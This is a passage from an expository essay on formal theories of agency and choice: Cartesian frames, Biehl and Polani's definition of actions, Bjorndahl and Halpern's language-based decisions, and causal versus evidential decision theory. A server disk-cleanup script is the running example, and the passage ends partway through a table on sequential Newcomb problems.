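Suppose the server can suffer an event like the meteor, a power cut that stops both the script and the backup job and leaves 5 GB free whichever phrase the program emits. With a column added for the power cut, the row for "free space" contains 13, 4 and 5, and the row for "wait" contains 5, 0 and 5. The program can no longer ensure {13, 4} or prevent {5, 0}, so it controls nothing. The frame contains no probabilities, so a power cut that happens once a century has the same effect as a daily one.

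A leaky boundary often adds such a column. If another user can delete the program's settings before the program reads them, then in some environment its choice never gets made. Control is therefore always relative to a list of environments, and any specification of what a program controls has to state which environments it excludes. Excluding a power cut doesn't make one less likely, so an engineer should check each assumption on the machine.

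A more cautious specification can keep the meteor strike as a possible outcome and make a weaker claim. The agent in the umbrella example can still ensure {*ur*, *us*, *m*}, which means "unless a meteor strikes, the agent has an umbrella". The corresponding claim for the server is that the disk will end the hour with 13 or 4 GB free unless the power fails.

### Choice as a starting point

Cartesian frames take choice as fundamental, so, as Shah notes, they don't apply directly to deterministic physical laws. To show how little a frame requires, he treats the Earth's atmosphere as an agent that can trap sunlight or not, in an environment where the ice sheets can melt or not. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if only one does, and cool if neither does. By "choosing" to trap sunlight, the atmosphere ensures that the world is neutral or hot. Shah calls this description unnatural and says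 that the atmosphere shouldn't be modelled as an agent, but the definition of a frame permits it. He also warns readers not to expect the theory to show how to find agents inside a neural network.

Garrabrant and colleagues accept this limit from the start. They say they aim to describe sets of acts and how they combine, and their basic building block is an agent that can choose freely among those acts. This division of labour is reasonable for an engineer who already knows which program she is specifying.

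Environments that predict or copy the agent pose a further difficulty, because the matrix must contain a world for every pair of option and environment, including pairs that never occur together. If two copies of the server program always emit the same phrase, a frame for one copy still contains a world in which it emits "free space" while the other waits. The frame cannot record that this world never happens, so a modeller who finds such a leak has to note it separately.

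### Actions in a system with fixed laws

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, addresses the question that frames leave open. In a system with fixed laws, such as the Game of Life, the laws determine everything that happens, apart from chance, so no part of the system can make anything else happen. Biehl therefore needs a different criterion from the one people usually use to distinguish actions from other events, which is that someone makes them happen.

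If the boundary runs between two fixed groups of variables, deriving the actions is fairly easy. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) treats one group as the agent's memory and the other as the environment. An action is the set of all memory states that have the same influence on the environment's next state. Likewise, a percept is the set of all environmental states that have the same influence on the next memory state. For the server program, "threshold 10 GB, last reading 5" and "threshold 8 GB, last reading 5" lead to the same phrase, so they belong to the same action if they affect nothing else. Biehl and Polani prove that adding these actions and percepts to the model leaves the probabilities of all memory and environmental states unchanged, so the actions capture all of the memory's influence on the environment. The program's actions would therefore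 automatically include the half-megabyte entries in its record, which no one had listed as an output.

The construction no longer works when the agent moves. In the Game of Life, for example, a pattern called a glider travels across the grid and occupies different cells at different times. To cover such cases, Biehl and Polani use spatiotemporal patterns. A trajectory gives the value of every variable at every time step, and a pattern gives only some of those values, such as those of a glider's cells along its path. A separate criterion determines which patterns count as entities, and an entity's environment at a given time is the state of everything else.

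Such a pattern is already fixed, including whatever the entity did, and so has no options left. Biehl and Polani therefore look for another entity that could have been in its place. An entity *x* that exists at times *t* and *t* + 1 performs an action at *t* if there is an entity *y*, also existing at both times, that meets four conditions:

1. *y* occurs in a different trajectory that has a probability above zero.
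2. At time *t*, *x* and *y* occupy the same variables.
3. At time *t*, everything outside them is the same in both trajectories.
4. At time *t* + 1, *x* and *y* differ.

The action is the state of *x* at *t* + 1, and the co-action is the state of *y* at *t* + 1. The definition is symmetric, so *y* performs an action too.

The third condition is the central one. Biehl observes that people tend to speak of actions when the causes of an event are hidden or hard to understand. The Romans, for example, attributed lightning to the gods, but hardly anyone does now that physics explains it. If the surroundings are identical in both trajectories, nothing in them, including any observer, contains information about which future will follow. An action in this sense is an event that no observer in the entity's surroundings could have predicted.

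Biehl and Polani call it a value action when *x* and *y* occupy the same variables at *t* + 1 but with different values, and an extent action when they occupy different variables. If the server program can either stay on its machine or move to another one overnight, moving is an extent action. An agent tied to fixed variables has only value actions.

### A person, the weather and a coin

A constructed example with two cells and two time steps shows what the definition includes. One cell contains a person, who at the first step either plans to take an umbrella or plans not to, and at the second either has one or doesn't. The other cell contains the weather, which is either rain or sun at both steps and doesn't change between them. All four starting combinations are equally likely. Suppose the person plans to take an umbrella, it is raining, and the rule is that people follow their plans. The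 person then has an umbrella at the second step.

To find out whether taking the umbrella is an action, we look for an alternative. In another trajectory, with probability 1/4, it is also raining, but the person plans not to take an umbrella and ends up without one. The two versions of the person occupy the same cell and have the same weather at the first step, but they differ at the second. Taking the umbrella is therefore an action, even though the rule completely determined it.

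If the rule is instead that the person takes an umbrella exactly when it rains, whatever the plan was, then every trajectory with rain at the first step leads to an umbrella, so there is no alternative and no action. Biehl and Polani prove more generally that, for agents with fixed variables, actions exist at a given time exactly when the environment's current state leaves some uncertainty about the agent's next state. In this example, that uncertainty is 1 bit if the plan determines whether the person takes an umbrella and 0 if the weather does.

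Under a third rule, a coin toss decides. Given the weather, the uncertainty is again 1 bit, so the definition counts the result of the toss as the person's action. Biehl and Polani raise this problem themselves and agree that random events shouldn't count as actions of agents. They rely on the criterion for entities, or a later definition of goals, to exclude such events.

Biehl's own criterion for entities, complete local integration, does exclude the coin. It requires every part of a pattern to make the other parts more probable. For each way of splitting the pattern into parts, one divides the probability of the whole by the product of the probabilities of the parts and takes the logarithm. The pattern is an entity if the result is above zero for every split. If the plan determines the outcome, "plans an umbrella, then has one" has probability 1/2, and its two parts have probability 1/2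 each, so the result is log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit. If a coin flip determines it, the whole has probability 1/4, and the result is 0.

| What decides | Uncertainty given the weather | Integration | Action, if any history of the person is an entity | Action, if entities must be integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 1 bit | 1 bit | Yes | Yes |
| Weather | 0 bits | 0 bits | No | No |
| Coin | 1 bit | 0 bits | Yes | No |

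By this criterion, the weather itself also performs an action when it continues to rain. "Rain, then rain" also has an integration of 1 bit, and in another trajectory the person has the same plan while the sun shines at both steps. Biehl describes his definition as deliberately weak and treats goal pursuit as a separate matter, which his thesis doesn't define. Without that definition, the account identifies events that the surroundings don't determine, a much larger class than the actions of agents. Biehl and Polani also concede that appealing to goals may not exclude random events, since random number generators can be useful.

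Biehl also considers the objection that the definition relies on alternative trajectories although everyone experiences only one history. He replies that anyone inside the system who tries to predict an acting entity lacks the information to tell which future will follow, so she has to include both futures in her model. This explains why the alternatives matter to an observer, but it doesn't show that the entity had a choice in any stronger sense, and Biehl doesn't claim that it did.

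The third condition also has an awkward consequence for agents that other people monitor. Suppose a third cell always contains a copy of the person's current plan. Two trajectories with different plans now also differ outside the person, so the alternative fails the third condition and taking the umbrella is no longer an action. The same would happen to the server program if a monitoring tool kept an exact copy of its internal state, even if nobody looked at the copy. Biehl and Polani allow that an event can be an action for some observers and predictable for others, which suggests fixing the problem by defining the environment as what a particular observer can see. Whether an event is an action would then depend on the observer, which their formal definition avoids.

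### What each approach takes for granted

A modeller who uses a Cartesian frame must already know the options, the environments and the worlds. Biehl's definition requires her to know the laws of the whole system and to have a criterion for entities, but she doesn't need to know in advance where the agent is.

A frame and Biehl's definition can also give different results for the same machine. Suppose the server program and its files lie inside the boundary, and its threshold is 10 GB in every trajectory that could occur. At a reading of 5 GB it always emits "free space". A frame can still list "wait" as an option, which is often useful to a designer comparing rules she might give the program. Biehl's definition only considers alternatives with a probability above zero. These may include a program with a different record of past hours. The definition would then count the program as acting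 because its records could have been different, even though every alternative also emits "free space".

A Biehl-style action also doesn't have to affect anything outside the entity, because the fourth condition compares only the entities themselves. In a frame, options that lead to the same worlds are duplicates, so a choice without consequences adds no action. The frame's approach is more useful for writing a specification, because readers mostly want to know what the agent's choices do to everything else.

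Biehl's approach would be more useful for finding an agent that nobody has labelled, but his criterion for entities is still impractical for large systems because the number of ways to split a pattern into parts grows so quickly, from 14 for a pattern of four values to 115,974 for a pattern of ten. Biehl calculates the entities and their actions only for very simple systems of two variables, and says that large systems would require significant approximations.

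## Stating what an action does when its description is incomplete

Writing down a Cartesian frame requires knowing what every option does in every environment. The server's operator usually knows less than that, and she gives an instruction such as "free up some space", which mentions one feature of the result and omits the rest. Such an instruction fits neither of decision theory's two classic accounts of an act well.

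### Functions and propositions

Savage defines an act as a function from states to outcomes, where a state is "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". Each row of the server's frame is a Savage act. Savage acts have semantic precision by definition, because the function assigns exactly one outcome to each state.

But someone has to supply the function. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) points out that people choose between things like "buy 100 shares of IBM" and "leave the money in the bank", which don't come with a list of states. Savage thought the decision maker constructs the states while thinking about the problem, but later theorists treated them as given.

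On Jeffrey's definition, "there is free space" could be an act as it stands, as long as the agent can make it true. The proposition is true in many possible worlds, and Jeffrey's theory values it by averaging the values of those worlds, weighted by their probability given the proposition. That average can be definite without determining which files the program deletes. Someone who asks for free space also wants a change to the disk as it is now and expects most of it to stay the same, which the proposition alone doesn't express.

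### What stays the same

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty, now known as the frame problem (these "frames" are not Garrabrant's). When they tried to describe a robot's world in formal logic, they found that they had to state what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. An axiom for moving one block doesn't imply that the other blocks stay where they are. With 10 actions and 20 facts, there are 200 action-fact pairs, and most need an axiom saying that the action doesn't affect the fact.

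The situation calculus, a logic for actions that McCarthy introduced in 1963, has a compact solution in a version that Ray Reiter published in 1991. It calls facts that can change "fluents". Each action gets an axiom stating when it is possible, and each fluent gets one axiom listing everything that can make it true or false. For the server, one of these would be:

*A backup exists after action* a *if and only if* a *is "make a backup", or a backup existed before and* a *is not "delete the backups".*

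This axiom covers every action that leaves the backup alone, so 20 facts need 20 axioms, one for each. But it only works for a list of actions with known effects. "Free up some space" is not on such a list, because it describes a result that either "delete the logs" or "delete the backups" would achieve.

A general rule that the world changes as little as possible does not always settle what an incompletely described action does. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a well-known counterexample, in which someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at a turkey named Fred. Two outcomes satisfy the rule equally well. Either Fred dies, or the gun becomes unloaded during the wait for no known reason and Fred survives.

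On the server, the rule's result depends on which facts the language covers. If the language covers only space and backups, deleting the logs is the smaller change. If it covers only space and logs, deleting the backups is the smaller change. If it covers all three, the two deletions are equally small changes.

### Actions made of descriptions

*Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) treats descriptions as incomplete and adds a separate component to fill them in. In one example, a policy-maker considers raising the minimum wage to $15. Everyone agrees that the minimum wage would then be $15, but people disagree about whether businesses would close or automate jobs. The 2021 theory covers single steps, and *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023) extends it to plans.

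They start with a finite set of primitive propositions and combine them into formulas with "and", "or" and "not". The 2023 version builds actions in four ways:

- *do*(φ) makes the formula φ true. The modeller chooses a finite set *F* of formulas that may appear here.
- *no-op* does nothing.
- *if* ψ *then* α *else* β tests whether ψ is true and carries out action α or action β accordingly.
- α; β carries out α and then β.

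A model contains a set Ω of states and specifies which primitive propositions are true in each. A selection function *sel* takes a state ω and a formula φ and returns one state, *sel*(ω, φ), in which φ is true. This is the state that results from *do*(φ) in ω. The test applies one of two functions, depending on whether its condition is true in the current state, and a sequence applies the second function to the state the first returns. Once the selection function is fixed, every action in the language has exactly one result in each state, however vague its wording.

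Robert Stalnaker introduced a formally identical function in 1968 to interpret counterfactuals, sentences about what would be true if something else were true. On his account, "if there were free space, there would still be a backup" is true if a backup exists in the selected state with free space. People usually think of the selected state as the closest one with free space. A common condition, called centering, requires the selected state to be the current one if φ is already true.

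The same selection function may not suit both purposes, even though they share the same mathematics. An administrator who says "if there were free space, last night's job would have finished" is probably imagining that customers had stored less. A deletion script can't bring about that state, even if it is the closest state with free space.

### A plan with two readings

Suppose the language has only two propositions, *backup* ("a backup exists") and *space* ("at least 10 GB is free"), which give four states. Of the 4⁴ = 256 functions from these states to themselves, 16 always lead to a state where *space* is true. Centering reduces the 16 to 4, so even in this tiny language, the description "free space" could still refer to any of four Savage acts.

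The server starts with a backup and 5 GB free, so *backup* is true and *space* is false. Two selection functions, Keep and Lose, differ only in what *do*(*space*) deletes, which is the logs under Keep and the backups under Lose. Both satisfy centering. Under both, *do*(*backup*) leads from a state with space but no backup to a state with a backup but no space, because a new backup needs 10 GB.

The operator wants both free space and a backup, so she writes the plan *do*(*space*); *do*(*backup*). Under Keep, the first step leaves 13 GB free and the second does nothing, because the backup is still there. Under Lose, the first step deletes the backup and leaves 15 GB free, and the second writes a new one and leaves 5 GB. Reversing the steps gives a different result only under Lose:

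| Plan | Result under Keep | Result under Lose |
|---|---|---|
| *do*(*space*); *do*(*backup*) | 13 GB free, backup | 5 GB free, backup |
| *do*(*backup*); *do*(*space*) | 13 GB free, backup | 15 GB free, no backup |

If the operator checks only whether a backup exists after the first plan, she can't tell the two readings apart. Under Lose, the plan's final state even has the same description in the language as its initial state. But on the real disk, the old backup is gone, along with any file a customer deleted last week and now wants back.

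### Canonical actions and cancellation

Bjorndahl and Halpern want to construct the selection function, along with probabilities and utilities, from an agent's preferences between actions, so they need a way to tell when two actions are equivalent before they have a selection function. This is easy in the one-step theory because the atom that is true at the start determines the result of every test. An atom is a complete description of which primitive propositions are true, such as "backup and no space". Each action can therefore be treated as a function from atoms to formulas.

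This method fails for plans such as *do*(*space*); *if backup then no-op else do*(*backup*). A backup exists at the start, but the test for it comes after the first step, and under Lose the test fails, so the starting atom doesn't determine what the plan does next.

Canonical actions solve this by resolving only what the starting atom determines. For each atom *a*, the canonical map *c*_α(*a*) gives the first step of α and leaves the rest as a plan. Its value has one of three forms: *no-op*, *do*(φ), or *do*(φ) followed by another canonical action. Each φ has a standard form, a list of the atoms that make it true. In the example, the first step is "reach one of the two states with space". The remaining plan has an instruction for each of the four atoms: do nothing in the two with a backup, and make one in the two without.

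The theorem's main assumption about preferences is the cancellation axiom. Let α ⪰ β mean that the agent considers α at least as good as β, and let double brackets stand for a collection in which repetitions count. Take two lists of actions, α₁, …, αₙ and β₁, …, βₙ, such that for every atom *a*

{{*c*_α₁(*a*), …, *c*_αₙ(*a*)}} = {{*c*_β₁(*a*), …, *c*_βₙ(*a*)}}.

Suppose the lists α₁, …, αₙ and β₁, …, βₙ contain the same canonical instructions from every starting point. If αᵢ ⪰ βᵢ for every *i* below *n*, then βₙ ⪰ αₙ. In other words, if every item before the last in the first list is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, the last item in the first list can't be strictly better than its counterpart.

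Suppose the operator thinks that freeing space only if a backup exists is at least as good as always freeing space. The axiom then implies that she considers doing nothing at least as good as freeing space only if no backup exists. The axiom applies because, in each state, the two conditional actions together contain one *do*(*space*) and one *no-op*, and so do "always free space" and "do nothing".

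Blume and colleagues show that, for a plain set of options, the simplest version of cancellation is equivalent to two familiar conditions: every option is at least as good as itself, and preferences are transitive. The version that compares options state by state also implies that a preference between two acts doesn't depend on what happens in states where they agree. These conditions together are still weaker than cancellation, and Blume and colleagues give an example with nine acts that satisfies all of them but violates cancellation. Bjorndahl and Halpern admit that cancellation is "not particularly intuitive" and hope to break it into simpler parts.

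### The representation theorem

The theorem states that if an agent's preferences over all actions are complete, transitive and satisfy cancellation, then there are a set of states, a selection function, a probability Pr and a utility *u* such that

α ⪰ β if and only if Σ Pr(ω) *u*(α(ω)) ≥ Σ Pr(ω) *u*(β(ω)),

where α(ω) is the state that results from carrying out α in ω. In other words, the agent chooses as if it first made every vague instruction definite and then maximized expected utility.

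The proof has four main steps:

1. Limit the plans to *k* steps, which leaves finitely many canonical actions. An earlier theorem by Blume and colleagues then supplies a number for each pair of a starting atom and a canonical instruction. Adding up an action's numbers over all starting atoms reproduces the agent's preferences.
2. Build states from trees. Each tree starts from an atom and branches into all the atoms at every step, and at each branching point it ranks them from closest to farthest. *do*(φ) moves to the closest one where φ is true. The state also records where the plan carried out so far would have led from other points in the tree. All trees are equally probable.
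3. Find the utilities by solving a system of linear equations, one for each canonical instruction. Bjorndahl and Halpern prove that the equations are independent, so a solution always exists.
4. Combine the results for all values of *k* into one model with infinite trees.

The number of trees grows quickly. Two propositions give four atoms, which can be ranked in 24 ways. A two-step tree has five branching points, so there are 4 × 24⁵ = 31,850,496 trees.

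### Whose reading is it?

The 2021 theorem derives the selection function from preferences. Suppose an agent has a backup and no free space, and is indifferent between "free space" and "free space and keep the backup". Bjorndahl and Halpern then count the state with the backup as at least as close as the one without it. This method needs three axioms besides cancellation. Making something true when it is already true must be as good as doing nothing, and closeness must be transitive. The third axiom implies that, in any starting state, a vague instruction is exactly as good as one of its precise versions.

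The 2023 theorem doesn't need these axioms, but we can learn much less from its selection function. The trees contain every possible ranking, so exactly half of the trees that start with a backup and no space put the state with the backup before the state without it. In the constructed model, then, *do*(*space*) keeps the backup with probability 1/2, whatever the agent prefers. The selection function and the probabilities are the same for every agent with the same language, and only the utilities differ.

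Suppose, for example, that an agent reads "free space" as keeping the backup, and the first step of the proof gives 1 for "free space", 1 for "free space and keep the backup" and 0 for "free space and lose the backup". If the utility were 1 with a backup and 0 without, "free space" would be worth only 1/2 in the model. One solution is to give the state without a backup a utility of 1 in trees that rank it ahead of the state with a backup, and −1 in the others. This reproduces all three numbers, but it hides the agent's reading of the instruction in its utilities.

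Cancellation alone allows an agent to strictly prefer "free space" to both "free space and keep the backup" and "free space and lose the backup". That would be a strange way to understand an instruction, and the third axiom of the 2021 theory rules it out. The older theorem is therefore the better guide to how an agent reads a vague instruction, although it covers only single steps.

Neither theorem shows that the agent's reading matches the instructor's. Bjorndahl and Halpern mention that two agents could have the same values and beliefs but different selection functions. Suppose the operator and the program both value space with a backup at 10, a backup without space at 4, and space without a backup at 0. If the operator reads "free space" as Keep, she values it at 10 and expects the program to do it. If the program reads it as Lose, it values the instruction at 0 and does nothing.

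She might conclude that the program doesn't want free space. To check, she can offer it a choice between "free space and keep the backup" and doing nothing. A program that shares her values but interprets "free space" differently will choose the first option, while one that dislikes free space will still do nothing.

This check fails for a program that doesn't care about backups, which is the program whose reading the operator most needs to know. If the program values space at 10 with or without a backup, it will accept "free space" and be indifferent between the two precise versions. Its choices are compatible with both Keep and Lose, so the operator can't tell from them which files it will delete.

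### How much preferences determine

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), a paper on attributing goals and beliefs to systems, notes that the classical representations of preferences are also not unique, but are unique up to fairly simple transformations. The language-based representation allows more variation. In the 2021 proof, ties in closeness can be broken either way, and the starting atoms can have any nonzero probabilities. If we make one starting atom twice as probable, we can halve the utilities of everything that follows from it and keep the same preferences. The agent's choices therefore don't determine how likely it thinks each starting state is.

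*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) presents a related theory in which primitive actions set particular variables to particular values, and equations determine the other variables. It derives a causal model, probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences between such actions. The causal model is unique if and only if, after any such action in any state the agent takes seriously, each remaining variable has exactly one value that the agent could also set directly without making the action better or worse.

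The program that is indifferent to backups also fails this condition. If it deletes the logs, it has no preference about whether someone then preserves or removes the backup, so its preferences fit both models in which deleting the logs affects the backup and models in which it doesn't.

Causal models also require a more specific instruction. If an equation computes free space from the files on the disk, an action that sets the variable "free space" to "yes" overrides the equation, and the model then has free space even though no file has been deleted. To describe a deletion, the operator has to set the variable for the logs or the one for the backups. She then no longer needs a selection function for "free space", but only because she has already decided how the program should free it.

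### Equivalent descriptions and small languages

Cancellation implies that an agent is indifferent between logically equivalent instructions, because they have the same canonical form. "Free space" is equivalent to "free space, and either keep the backup or don't". Many people would take the second as permission to delete the backup, and a theory that satisfies cancellation can't represent those people.

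The cancellation axiom does not by itself require an agent to recognize equivalences that depend on knowledge of the world. Blume and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. When the outcomes were given as numbers of survivors, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% when the same outcomes were given as numbers of deaths. If "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are separate primitive propositions, propositional logic does not make them equivalent, so these preferences are consistent with cancellation. A modeller who wants the agent to recognize the equivalence has to add it as an axiom. The server's specification would likewise have to state that "at least 10 GB free" and "at most 90 GB used" mean the same thing.

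The finite language causes more trouble because the server's model, with only two propositions, can't distinguish last week's backup from tonight's, or 15 GB free from 23 GB. If 23 GB were free, a new backup would leave 13 GB, and *space* would still be true. A single rule for *do*(*backup*) in the four-state model is therefore wrong for some real disks.

Adding propositions helps, but each instruction then leaves more atoms open. With 20 propositions there are 1,048,576 atoms, and an instruction that mentions one proposition is compatible with half of them. The 2021 method also needs preferences about every pair of atoms, or about 550 billion pairs for each starting atom. Bjorndahl and Halpern leave open whether fewer comparisons would be enough. A designer who controls the program can avoid this problem by writing the selection function herself, for instance as an ordered list of files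 that the script may delete.

### Preparing for the worst reading

An agent can evaluate an incomplete description without settling on one result. Piermont and Pivato (2024), in *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences*, model someone who judges a description by the worst outcome that satisfies it, as a negotiator might judge a contract clause. If σ(*a*) is the set of outcomes that satisfy description *a*, then *a* is at least as good as *b* when every outcome in σ(*a*) is at least as good as some outcome in σ(*b*).

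Two axioms characterize these preferences:

- A more specific description is at least as good as a less specific one.
- If two descriptions are each strictly better than *b*, then so is "one or the other".

Adding a third, more technical axiom guarantees a unique minimal representation. The language needs "and" and "or", but it doesn't need "not", because it may make sense to talk about all apples but not about all non-apples. Piermont and Pivato also mention the optimistic counterpart, which suits an agent that expects to choose the outcome itself.

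The server example shows how pessimism differs from a selection function. The operator wants to keep the backup in the first column below, but would rather lose it in the second, perhaps because it contains data she has promised to erase.

| How the agent resolves "free space" | Keeping the backup is worth 10, losing it 0 | Keeping the backup is worth 0, losing it 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 10 | 0 |
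| Lose | 0 | 10 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 |
| Best case | 10 | 10 |
| Average, both equally likely | 5 | 5 |

Lose and the worst case have the same value in the first column but different values in the second, because a selection function picks a state, while the pessimist picks whatever is worst. The first axiom provides another test, since it requires a pessimist to consider "free space and lose the backup" at least as good as "free space". An agent that values the backup and reads the instruction as Keep considers the first option worse.

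If doing nothing is worth 4, the pessimist refuses "free space" in both columns. It can safely ignore how the operator reads her own words, but it will refuse most short instructions, since "free space" is also compatible with deleting all 75 GB of customers' data. The operator would have to rule out every result worse than doing nothing, which again means listing what should stay the same. Piermont and Pivato's model also has no starting states or sequences, so it can't represent the operator's two-step plan.

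## Evaluating an action before it is taken

Even when a specification lists every effect of "free space", the server program still has to estimate what will happen after each phrase and choose the better phrase. An embedded agent can make this estimate in two ways, because its choice is also evidence about the machine it runs on.

Suppose the server's disk may be failing. A failing disk can corrupt the program's settings, and a program with corrupted settings frees space more often. The program can't check the disk or its own settings. The numbers are:

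- The disk is failing with probability 0.2.
- The program frees space with probability 0.9 if the disk is failing and 0.3 if it is healthy.
- Freeing space is worth 1, and a failing disk costs 5 whatever the program does.

Emitting "free space" is a way to get more room, but it is also evidence that the disk is failing. A selection function doesn't determine how to combine these two considerations, because it gives a result for each starting state but not the state's probability.

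### Conditioning and intervention

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe such situations with three variables: a hidden state *s*, an action *a* and a percept *e*. The hidden state influences both the action and the percept, and the action influences the percept. The arrows in the causal graph are therefore *s* → *a*, *s* → *e* and *a* → *e*, and the probability of any combination is a product of three factors:

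P(*s*, *a*, *e*) = P(*s*) P(*a* | *s*) P(*e* | *s*, *a*)

In the server example, *s* is the condition of the disk, and *e* is an hourly report that shows the free space and any disk failure.

Conditioning treats the action as something the program has learned, and updates the probability of the hidden state:

P(*e* | *a*) = Σ P(*e* | *s*, *a*) P(*s* | *a*)

Intervention treats the action as set from outside. Judea Pearl's do-operator, written do(*a*), deletes the factor P(*a* | *s*), which describes what normally causes the action, and keeps the other two:

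P(*e* | do(*a*)) = Σ P(*e* | *s*, *a*) P(*s*)

Both sums run over the hidden states. They differ only in whether they use P(*s* | *a*), the probability of a failing disk given what the program did, or P(*s*), the probability without that information.

On 1,000 such servers, we would expect the following:

| | Disk failing | Disk healthy | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program frees space | 180 servers | 240 servers | −1.14 |
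| Program waits | 20 servers | 560 servers | −0.17 |

Conditioning uses one row at a time. Of the 420 servers where the program frees space, 180 have a failing disk, so the average value is 1 − 5 × 180/420, or about −1.14. Where the program waits, the average is −5 × 20/580, or about −0.17. By this calculation, the program should wait.

Intervention means calculating what would happen if an engineer made all 1,000 programs emit the same phrase. Whichever phrase it was, 200 disks would be failing. The average would be 1 − 5 × 0.2 = 0 if every program freed space and −1 if every program waited, so by this calculation the program should free space.

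Both calculations are correct. The expected value is −1.14 for a server picked at random from those that freed space, and 0 for installing the rule "always free space". "Free space" is semantically precise in this example, since each condition of the disk leads to exactly one result. The ambiguity arises when the program averages over conditions it can't see. Everitt and colleagues point out that Savage's theory requires a probability distribution over percepts for each action but doesn't determine which of these two distributions to use.

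The result of the do-operator also depends on what the modeller puts in the graph. Suppose an engineer records only phrases and hourly results, and builds a model with no variable for the disk's condition. Her model predicts the same percepts after each phrase as the full model, but it has no arrow into the action for the do-operator to cut. Intervention then gives −1.14 and −0.17, the same as conditioning. Everitt and colleagues call it an open question how to decide, in general, which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

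### Causal and evidential decision theory

Evidential decision theory, which Jeffrey defended, and causal decision theory both recommend the action with the highest expected utility. The evidential theory calculates expected utility by conditioning on the action, while the causal theory calculates it by intervening on the action. Each theory has a well-known problem case.

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already filled the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Everitt and colleagues give "full" and "empty" equal prior probability. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, conditioning on the action gives an expected payoff of $990,000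 for one box and $11,000 for both, while intervening on it gives $500,000 and $501,000.

Evidential theorists point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars. Causal theorists reply that the box is already full or empty, so taking both adds $1,000 in either case. The theories disagree whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, because one-boxing then has the higher conditional value. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

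The toxoplasmosis problem has the same structure as the failing disk. A parasite makes people fond of cats and also makes them ill. Half the population has it, and 80% of infected people would pet a kitten, compared with 20% of healthy people. Petting is worth 1 and the parasite costs 10. Conditioning gives −7 for petting and −2 for not petting, so the evidential agent leaves the kitten alone. Intervention gives −4 and −5, so the causal agent pets it. (Philosophers used to tell this story about a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer, but Everitt and colleagues find that version confusing because smoking really does cause cancer.)

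Evidential theorists reply that an agent that notices its own urge to act learns nothing more from acting on it. This is called the tickle defence. In the server case, suppose that 6/7 of failing disks corrupt the settings and healthy disks never do. Suppose also that a program with corrupted settings always frees space, and one with intact settings does so 30% of the time, which reproduces the original 0.9 and 0.3. If the program can read its settings and finds them intact, the probability of a failing disk is 1/29 whichever phrase it emits. Conditioning then gives about 0.83 for freeing space and −0.17 for waiting, so both theories recommend freeing space. But the defence only works if the agent can observe everything that connects the hidden state to its choice.

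Causal theorists must instead explain what "if the program had waited" means. In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) considers a world with deterministic laws. On standard theories of counterfactuals, if you had chosen differently, either something would have violated the laws of nature or the universe would have started differently. Neither seems right, because your choice doesn't cause the laws or the beginning of the universe, and Gallow notes that this causes trouble for causal decision theory. He proposes an account of counterfactuals on which a different choice would have required neither. The do-operator avoids the question by cutting the arrow into the action, but the result may describe something the machine could never do. If the settings fully determine the phrase, the same settings can't produce both "free space" and "wait".

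Everitt and colleagues consider one decision theory better than another if its followers end up with more utility. By that standard, causal theory fails in Newcomb's problem and evidential theory fails in the kitten example, so they accept neither as final. Many causal theorists would reject this test for Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has already rewarded people for their disposition and the only choice left is whether to take an extra $1,000.

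Part of the dispute between causal and evidential evaluation disappears once a designer specifies what she is intervening on. Suppose an administrator reads a program's code on Sunday and installs a new disk, worth 100, if she expects the program to wait on Monday rather than free space, which is worth 1. Her predictions are correct 90% of the time. On Monday, a causal program that assigns a 50% probability to the new disk being there calculates a value of 51 for freeing space and 50 for waiting. An evidential program calculates 11 and 90. A designer who writes the program's rule on Saturday also gets 11 and 90 using purely causal reasoning, because the rule affects what the administrator reads. A designer should therefore specify whether the value of an action assumes a change to the rule or only to a single output.

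### Decisions in sequence

The server program chooses every hour, so it also needs to account for its later choices. Everitt and colleagues extend both theories to an agent with a fixed lifetime. Let *u*(*e*) be the utility of a percept and *V*(*h a*) the value of doing *a* after the history *h* and then following the policy. The value after the last step is zero. Working backwards from there, the three theories are:

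- Action-evidential: *V*(*h a*) = Σ μ(*e* | *h*, *a*) [*u*(*e*) + *V*(*h a e*)]
- Policy-evidential: *V*(*h a*) = Σ μ(*e* | *h*, *a*, later policy) [*u*(*e*) + *V*(*h a e*)]
- Causal: *V*(*h a*) = Σ μ(*e* | *h*, do(*a*)) [*u*(*e*) + *V*(*h a e*)]

The sums run over the possible next percepts. The first theory counts the next action as evidence, and the second also counts everything the agent would do later, including its responses to percepts it may never receive. Each theory recommends a policy that is best at every step and time-consistent, meaning the agent will still want to follow it at later steps.

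Under all three theories, an agent treats its past actions as evidence. A causal program that frees space at three o'clock assigns, while choosing, a probability of 0.2 that the disk is failing. At four o'clock it assigns 0.43, unless it has since received other evidence about the disk.

Causal theory has only one extension because an intervention on a later action carries no information about the hidden state. Calculating the probability of the next percept involves adding up the probabilities of everything that could follow it. These add up to 1 whatever the later actions are, so the later part of the policy doesn't affect the result. Conditioning on a later action does affect it, because conditioning changes the probability of *s*.

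Everitt and colleagues test the theories on two extended versions of Newcomb's problem, again with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. In one, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. In the other, it may pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. The signature comes before the prediction, so the predictor takes it into account. The values are in dollars:

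| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
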